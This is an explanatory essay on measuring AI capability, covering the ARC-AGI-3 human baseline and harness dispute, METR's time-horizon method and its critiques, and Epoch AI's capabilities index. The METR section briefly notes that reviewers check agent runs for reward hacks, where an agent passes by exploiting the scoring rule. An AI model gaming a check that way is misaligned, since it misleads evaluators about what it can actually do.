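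The human results are harder to summarise. ARC Prize (2026) claimed at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%, a figure that predates a small change to the scoring rule. The 100% means that at least two people beat each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. All ten testers finished one public game, while only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimates from the public game logs that the average tester would score 48%. The earlier versions set a similar standard. Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle had to be solvable by two people within two attempts. For ARC-AGI-1, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

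The pseudonymous critic momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the launch comparison "basically p-hacking", because the foundation took its human baseline only from people who succeeded and then heavily penalised any agent that was slower. The criticism of the headline figure is fair. An agent that finished only the first level of every five-level game, with 3.7 times the human number of actions, would score 0.5%, which understates its ability. The critic also complains that the score hides superhuman performance. The total does hide it, but it is visible in the action counts for each level, and the foundation has published such comparisons. The squared penalty does not explain the recent gains, since every model is scored with the same formula.

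### The dispute over the harness

At first, the foundation's official results came from models without tools or a specially built harness. It had found that a harness could contain much of the solution. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when it used a harness developed by researchers at Duke University, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness.

OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from past moves and brief notes. The set-up also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises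 a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing a sixth as much output.

Chollet largely accepts the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

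The foundation therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model must write down anything it wants to remember in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's two settings. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these scores on 55 private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
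|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort, so memory seems to have held it back more than reasoning did. Oddly, Astra's Standard score was lower with a little private reasoning than with none, which also supports this. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, though we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

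OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its launch table listed scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI said that Astra's harness changed two settings to match real use better and did not target the benchmark. The technology site TNW objects, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that the table compares scores from two different set-ups and that the like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW also says that OpenAI declared "the AGI era" based on the higher score.

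The 99.9% score is a fair measure of what Astra can do with settings any customer can use, because the adapter contains no advice about the games and so passes the test Chollet set in July. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. ARC Prize now publishes both, but maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

The foundation did not conclude that Astra was AGI, even after the higher score. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. However, its earlier publicity had encouraged a bolder interpretation. Semafor covered the launch under the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*,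 and quoted Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

### What a solved novelty test shows

Some of the evidence does suggest that Astra learns unfamiliar things well. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when the systems won. The foundation also found that Astra invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. The best adapter run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 plus any bonus for a human tester. The foundation counted actions instead of money or computing time, which favours a system that can think at length before it moves.

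Training aimed at this kind of game could also have produced the gains. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still train it on thousands of imitations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though the results can't show what data Anthropic used. Testing Astra on games from an unrelated designer would be a good way to distinguish between the two explanations.

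The test may also be too narrow for either explanation to matter much outside it. TNW reports that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The eightfold improvement at learning games therefore came with no overall gain on a broader set of tasks.

Researchers disagree about which ability limits performance in the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that it is perception, not planning. The foundation had ruled out perception because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% through the same text interface. But the Duke harness let the model run code to process what it had seen, which might have compensated for poor perception.

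### New versions as part of the method

The foundation answers such doubts by saying that no single version was meant to settle the matter. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, which changes as AI improves. For each version, the designers look for tasks that people learn easily and AI doesn't. Once AI systems solve those tasks, the designers look for new ones, and the evidence for AGI would be their failure to find any.

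This answers the charge that the foundation changes its standard whenever a model does well, but it makes the conclusion depend on the designers' ingenuity. If they find no new gap, there may be none, or they may not have thought of the right task. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Few of the people it tested could do either, so these tests could not rely on comparison with ordinary human learners, as the first three versions did.

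## Measuring the length of tasks an agent can finish

Scores on successive versions of ARC-AGI aren't directly comparable, and an employer can't tell from a score of 60% on either version what work an agent could do. METR proposes a scale meant to avoid both problems. It measures the length of the tasks an agent can finish, based on how long they take skilled people. The scale covers both a model that manages half-minute tasks and one that manages half-day tasks, and the difference between them is easy to picture.

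METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the motive for measuring task length. Leading models already beat experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost, but these results were a poor guide to the work the models could do. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examine METR's statistics critically but consider its key idea to be linking model performance to the time tasks take humans. They compare this to the Lexile Framework, which places reading test scores on a scale that has meaning outside the test.

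### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, using three sets of tasks. RE-Bench contains research engineering problems in machine learning, HCAST contains a wider range of software tasks, and SWAA contains 66 short software tasks. Professionals typically make about four attempts at each task, and the times of the successful attempts determine its length. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks in the suite it used in 2026 and used an expert's estimate instead.

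METR then runs each agent on every task, currently six times. Reviewers look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent passed by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task, and change the score where necessary. This leaves a list of passes and failures for tasks of known length. METR fits a curve to the list:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of passing a task that takes people *t* minutes, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. The fitted values of *h* and β are those that best match the passes and failures. The slope β describes how quickly the chance of passing falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in the brackets is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

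Agents tend to succeed or fail at related tasks together, so METR weights each family of tasks by the square root of its size. Nine variants of one problem count as about three tasks.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, the expression inside σ has to equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 halvings shorter than 240 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore 240/2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. The same curve gives these chances at other lengths:

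| Time a skilled person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic because it makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. The choice of success rate matters a lot, since the 99% horizon on this curve would be only 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. A company that needs an agent to succeed almost every time can't judge from the 50% horizon whether the agent is reliable enough.

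The gap between the two published horizons is sometimes much wider. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first measured Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.4. The Decoder concluded that the model's advantage lay mainly in longer tasks. Part of the gap may be noise, since work for METR found that a single slope shared by all agents predicts results on held-out tasks better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent.

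### What a four-hour horizon means

The horizon measures a task's difficulty in human working time, so an agent with a four-hour horizon does not necessarily work for four hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

An agent's time horizon also isn't the longest task it can finish, although *METR Time Horizons*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes it that way. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and looked separately at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If such an agent fails a two-hour task, trying again may not help, because the task may be one it never completes.

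METR does not count many short tasks as one long task. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems would take a person 1,000 hours, but METR would treat it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

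The figure also depends on whose working time METR measures. Its professionals were skilled but new to the code, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. If contractors on every project were 5 to 18 times slower than the regular maintainers, as they were on METR's own code, a horizon of 12 contractor hours would equal 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work. The shorter figures are more relevant to an employer thinking of replacing an experienced programmer.

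### A rising series and a shortage of long tasks

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models, mostly as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported them:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
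| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew about 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth in 2024.

METR has revised both its tasks and its calculations. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to new software, but attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs. GPT-5's horizon was first measured at 2 hours 17 minutes but was about 3 hours in Lee's article that April, so a revision can considerably change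 the same model's measured horizon.

The January revision gave a doubling time of 196 days for the series since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. The series since 2019 kept the original estimates for some of the oldest models because METR didn't retest them. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, horizons would grow enough to offset a 20% reduction in about a month.

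The shortage of long tasks was a bigger problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually passes and others that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

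The formula shows why short tasks can't narrow such an interval. Take two agents with a slope of 0.6 and horizons of 5 and 66 hours. They would succeed on 80% and 97% of one-hour tasks, and on 17% and 66% of 30-hour tasks. A modest number of 30-hour tasks would be enough to tell them apart, but the 17-point difference on one-hour tasks could come from a slightly different slope or a few faulty tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

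Some people at METR doubted that the organization could build harder tasks quickly enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a staff member in March 2026, points out that agents had already produced a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run). The results were imperfect, but such projects would take a person weeks or months. The projects were also very well specified, so they are better evidence of the most an agent can do under good conditions than of its average success on month-long work. The staff member thought colleagues might struggle to create comparable software tasks that could still measure agents at the end of the year.

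### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results from an expanded task suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

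Estimating how long a task takes people is much cheaper than timing them. Timing four people on a month-long task would require about 640 hours of paid work, and roughly half the attempts at the longer tasks in the original study ended without success. But estimates make the unit of measurement depend on somebody's judgement. If the estimates for the longest tasks were all twice as long as they should be, a horizon among those tasks would be too, and the error would look like an extra doubling.

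This kind of error would not affect the doubling time if it made every estimate too long by the same factor, because all the horizons would rise together. An error that changes with task length could distort the doubling time. If people judged one-day tasks accurately but estimated one-month tasks at two months, progress would appear to speed up as models moved from the timed tasks to the estimated ones.

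Choices in the statistical analysis can also change the figures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours lowered 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It also suggested that the published 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though anything from no change to a 50% increase remained possible.

### Does every doubling mean the same thing?

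METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty for AI, whether the task grows from 5 to 10 minutes or from 5 to 10 hours. Better time estimates would not remove this assumption. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption in October 2026 with the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks.

Their first model replaces the straight line in log₂ *t* with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The curve can bend but must never fall as human time increases, and all the AI systems share it. METR had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each system.

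The second model adds item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each task has its own difficulty, θ, which replaces log₂ *t* in the formula:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The function *f* is the shared curve, and the two effects allow one 20-minute task to be harder for AI than another. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one agent on one task to have the same result. Because of this tendency, six passes on a single task are weaker evidence of general ability than one pass on each of six unrelated tasks.

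Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by fitting each one to four fifths of the data and testing its predictions on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth. Their new models predicted success better overall than the straight-line version.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. The average 30-minute task in METR's suite was therefore only slightly harder for an AI system than the average 2-minute one. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are also hard to estimate, because a small improvement in an agent's success rate can move its horizon by many minutes.

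The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes took 21 months. Most of it fell in the flat region and required a smaller gain in ability than it appears to on METR's chart. The rise from 40 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours took 14 months and fell where doublings are closer to equal steps. The reanalysis therefore gives no reason to think that METR has exaggerated recent progress, and if anything it strengthens the contrast between the slower early period and the faster recent one. However, the curve is least certain at the top, where only 31 tasks take eight hours or more.

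*How to game the METR plot* makes the broader criticism that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic formula, because a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the line. It adds that METR chooses models likely to advance the frontier and tests them on the kinds of task that developers are trying to make models better at.

The horizon can grow exponentially while models improve at a constant rate, if each doubling in task length is an equal step in difficulty. Suppose a suite has tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, and each new model solves exactly one more task than the last. The horizon would double with each model, even though progress through the suite was steady.

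But the formula can't determine when models will solve the next task. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used in fitting the curves, and describe the exponential growth as entirely empirical. If twice as much time had passed before models could solve each additional task, the doubling time would have been twice as long. The original study also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports, with a doubling time of under three months. The human times for those tasks were estimates, so the result is better evidence that the trend extends beyond METR's tasks than it is of the trend's exact speed.

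### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Even if the statistics are sound, the tasks may not resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so contrived that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Much of the evidence comes from Kwa and colleagues' own list of ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes.

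Lee adds that real workplace tasks are often connected and involve other people. Sometimes nobody has decided what needs doing, or the aim changes halfway through. People may also disagree about whether the finished work is any good. A programmer who spends a day on a vague customer request may use most of it to find out what the customer wants, whereas an agent in METR's suite receives that information in its instructions.

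Witkin also objects that METR drew its human times from a small and biased sample of its own peers. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute figures but a weaker reason to distrust the trend, since people who were uniformly too slow or too fast would change every horizon by the same factor.

METR agrees with much of the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. It describes them as "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor" and says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. In later work, it found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

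METR defends the growth rate. It reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels, and the original study repeated the analysis on subsets of tasks that differed in messiness. A steady rise across varied software tasks is good evidence that agents have become much better at well-specified software work, which answers Witkin's claim that the results reveal almost nothing. The rise doesn't show how long agents would take to become equally good at vaguer work. OpenAI, for instance, reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

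The gap might persist because of how developers train models. Much of their recent progress in programming and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answer, and it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success may take months to become clear. METR needed automatic scoring for similar practical reasons, so its original suite consists of the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do.

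The November update describes tasks meant to measure what that suite leaves out. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a similar task in September, testing Claude Opus 5.5 on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

The models did poorly compared with their results on software. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models fell short of people at scoring the arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still improved on evaluation design, reaching "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. The two findings on evaluation design are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation could clear METR's bar without being useful.

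METR can't easily turn these results into a time horizon because the formula requires a pass or a failure for each attempt and many tasks of different lengths. Expert reviewers can set a pass mark, but they work slowly, may disagree with one another and may have standards that other organisations don't share. If an agent fails every attempt at one kind of task, METR can tell that the task is beyond the agent but not by how much.

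Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative tests but said that researchers need to do much more work. Moving up one verbal grade in a year is a real improvement, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. Matt Putz, who contributed to the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

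## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

When agents become too capable for METR's task suite, METR has to find harder tasks and time or estimate how long they take people. An easier way to track general capability is to reuse existing benchmark scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. If the scores correlate closely enough, a single number could summarise them.

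The best-known score of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed together. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

### How the index turns scores into points

Epoch AI compares the idea to chess, where players have ratings and so do chess puzzles. Each AI model gets a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α. The formula for a model's expected score is:

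score = σ(α(C − D))

σ is the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a narrow range of capability.

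Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is Chollet's set of grid puzzles. Two models with capabilities of 140 and 150 would have these expected scores:

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

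For the weaker model on WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × (140 − 145.4), or −0.43, and σ(−0.43) is 39%. The same 10-point difference in capability corresponds to a difference of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities near 145, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

In practice, Epoch AI starts with the scores and looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

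### Comparing models that never took the same test

The missing scores don't prevent a comparison as long as the tests overlap. Suppose three models have taken two benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | 50% | Not tested |
| From 2025 | 88% | 27% |
| From 2026 | Not tested | 73% |

The 2023 model's capability equals the difficulty of the older benchmark. The 2025 model is 20 points above that, since σ(0.1 × 20) is 88%. It is also 10 points below the difficulty of the newer benchmark, which is therefore 30 points harder than the older one. The 2026 model is 10 points above the difficulty of the newer benchmark, so it is 40 points ahead of the 2023 model, although the two models have no test in common.

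This example depends entirely on the 2025 model. If its developer had trained it on questions like those in the older benchmark, the 40-point gap would be too large. The real index links benchmarks through many models, which reduces the effect of any one of them. Epoch AI added older benchmarks to cover a wider range of difficulty, and it includes a model only if it has at least four scores. The links are weakest at the top of the scale. Few models had yet done well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how difficult those benchmarks are.

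The zero of the scale and the size of a point are both arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale of the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, percentage differences between scores are meaningless. GPT-5 scored 66% higher than GPT-4 in Ho and colleagues' original units (2.65 versus 1.60), but only 19% higher on the ECI.

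### Faster growth since 2024

These models were all at or near the frontier when they came out:

| Model | Released | ECI | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 15 |

Epoch AI has also published a score of 167 for Astra. Scores shift slightly as new results come in, because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks jointly.

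The table exaggerates the change in 2024 because GPT-4 scored unusually high for its release date. Claude 2.0, released four months later, scored lower. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the whole series of leading models, choosing the meeting point that best fit the data. The lines met in April 2024, and the second was 1.95 times as steep as the first.

Ho and colleagues had decided to count an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled, and that result fell just short. They had also tried this test on simulated data, where it usually detected a real doubling within two or three months but also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

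Epoch AI's later report *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Barry, who now manages the index, calls the evidence "pretty conclusive" in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* (2026). The growth rate has changed little since then, as the last two rows of the table show.

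Small gaps between models' scores are less reliable than the long-term rise. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a newer method that gives each score a range of plausible values, but the method's handling of perfect scores is a weakness. The S-curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies only 22. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that this choice affects the index. The effect is largest for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores.

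### One general ability or several?

The formula assumes that a single number describes each model. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing predicted scores with real ones. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

Those figures don't prove that AI models have one underlying ability. The data cover several years, and newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks could rise together even if they measured separate abilities. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary also rise together, though neither causes the other. A harder test would be whether one number still predicts the differences between models released in the same month.

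Models of similar overall strength differ in consistent ways. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who found that two dimensions explained most of the variance in scores. The first was close to the ECI. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it describes a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models, which are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

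Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for some subjects. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
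| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Not given | 167 |

Astra's 2-point lead in the general index therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks, and a collection with more software tests could put Fable 5.1 first. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Reversing a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and Astra would require leaving out most of what benchmarks now test.

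The index also can't measure how AI models compare with people, because it rates benchmarks by how hard they are for AI. The order of difficulty can be very different for humans. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 games would have ranked among the hardest benchmarks when they launched, although ordinary people could finish them.

### Does a point always mean the same amount?

Faster growth in the index means faster growth in capability only if every point represents the same amount of capability. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that researchers in his own field assume, without testing it, that abilities come in equal units. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but we can't work out from the marks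 how much better.

The same objection applies to the ECI. Here are the four leading models again, with two other scales that keep them in the same order:

| Model | ECI | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 115 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 129 | 144 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 142 | 150.5 |

Progress is steady at 12 points a year on Scale A, but slows from 24 points a year to 12 and then 6 on Scale B. Both scales can reproduce all of the ECI's benchmark predictions if each benchmark's curve stretches or shrinks to match the scale.

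The case for the ECI over its rivals depends on the assumption that all benchmarks share the same S-shape and differ only in position and slope. Ho and colleagues chose this shape for simplicity and because scores generally follow a rough S-curve as models improve. But many different curves are roughly S-shaped.

If a point above 130 represented half as much capability as a point below it, a benchmark on which only models above 130 score well would still fit the formula perfectly, with twice the slope. A benchmark that every model above 130 has saturated would also fit perfectly. The error would show up only as a lopsided curve on benchmarks that distinguish among models both below and above 130. The case for acceleration in 2024 therefore depends heavily on these benchmarks, which connect the older models to the newer ones.

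The mix of tests may have changed as well. Ho and colleagues say their collection is probably biased towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. If benchmark makers responded to reasoning models by writing more tests of reasoning, the index would have shifted towards what the new models did best. Progress could then appear to speed up even if the models' other abilities improved at the old rate.

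Several useful conclusions do not depend on equal units. Astra is ahead of GPT-5, and GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4, on any scale that preserves the order. An open model that first equalled GPT-5's score in May 2026 would also be nine months behind the frontier on any such scale. Comparing the computing power used to train two equally capable models does not require equal units either. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Their figure is less certain because it does rely on an assumption about the scale, that capability has a linear relationship with the logarithm of computing power, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

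Because of this objection, the ECI alone can't support claims about the size of a jump. It can't show that the advance from GPT-5 to Astra was smaller than the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, or that capability grew twice as fast after April 2024. Progress may have accelerated, but establishing that requires evidence from outside the index.

### Tying the points to working time

One way to supply that support is to link the index to a quantity with real units. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizon, fitting a line to about 60% of the models that had both scores and testing it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

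In Ho and colleagues' original units, the conversion is:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's estimates. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that rate still holds, Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 means about three doublings, or a horizon of roughly 28 hours. That would be longer than METR's older task suite could measure reliably.

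The link makes a point on the score easier to interpret, but it doesn't establish which scale measures capability. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about two and a half times its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If capability is proportional to hours, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress. If each doubling counts equally, it was a little over one doubling in a long series. The second interpretation seems more sensible, but the data can't show that it's correct.

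A claim about working time avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which scale someone prefers for intelligence. The faster growth in time horizons that Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2024 means that agents moved on to longer tasks more quickly. Ho and colleagues put this acceleration at 1.75-fold, from a doubling every seven months to one every four, which is similar to their own estimate of 1.95-fold.

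The agreement is encouraging, though the two measures aren't fully independent. Both draw largely on automatically scored tasks, which suit developers' training methods best. The other metrics in Epoch AI's April report aren't fully independent either, since its mathematics index reuses benchmarks from the general one. Of the four metrics, only WeirdML lacked strong evidence of acceleration. Because WeirdML is a single benchmark, a changing mix of tests can't distort it, but it covers only one kind of work.

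## Judging AI by the work it does outside tests

Some critics think METR's time horizon and the ECI are poor guides to competence because they rely on automatically scored tasks. These critics would rather look at the jobs people actually give to AI, and ask whether an agent finishes a job to a standard its user accepts and whether the user still saves effort after counting the work of checking the result.

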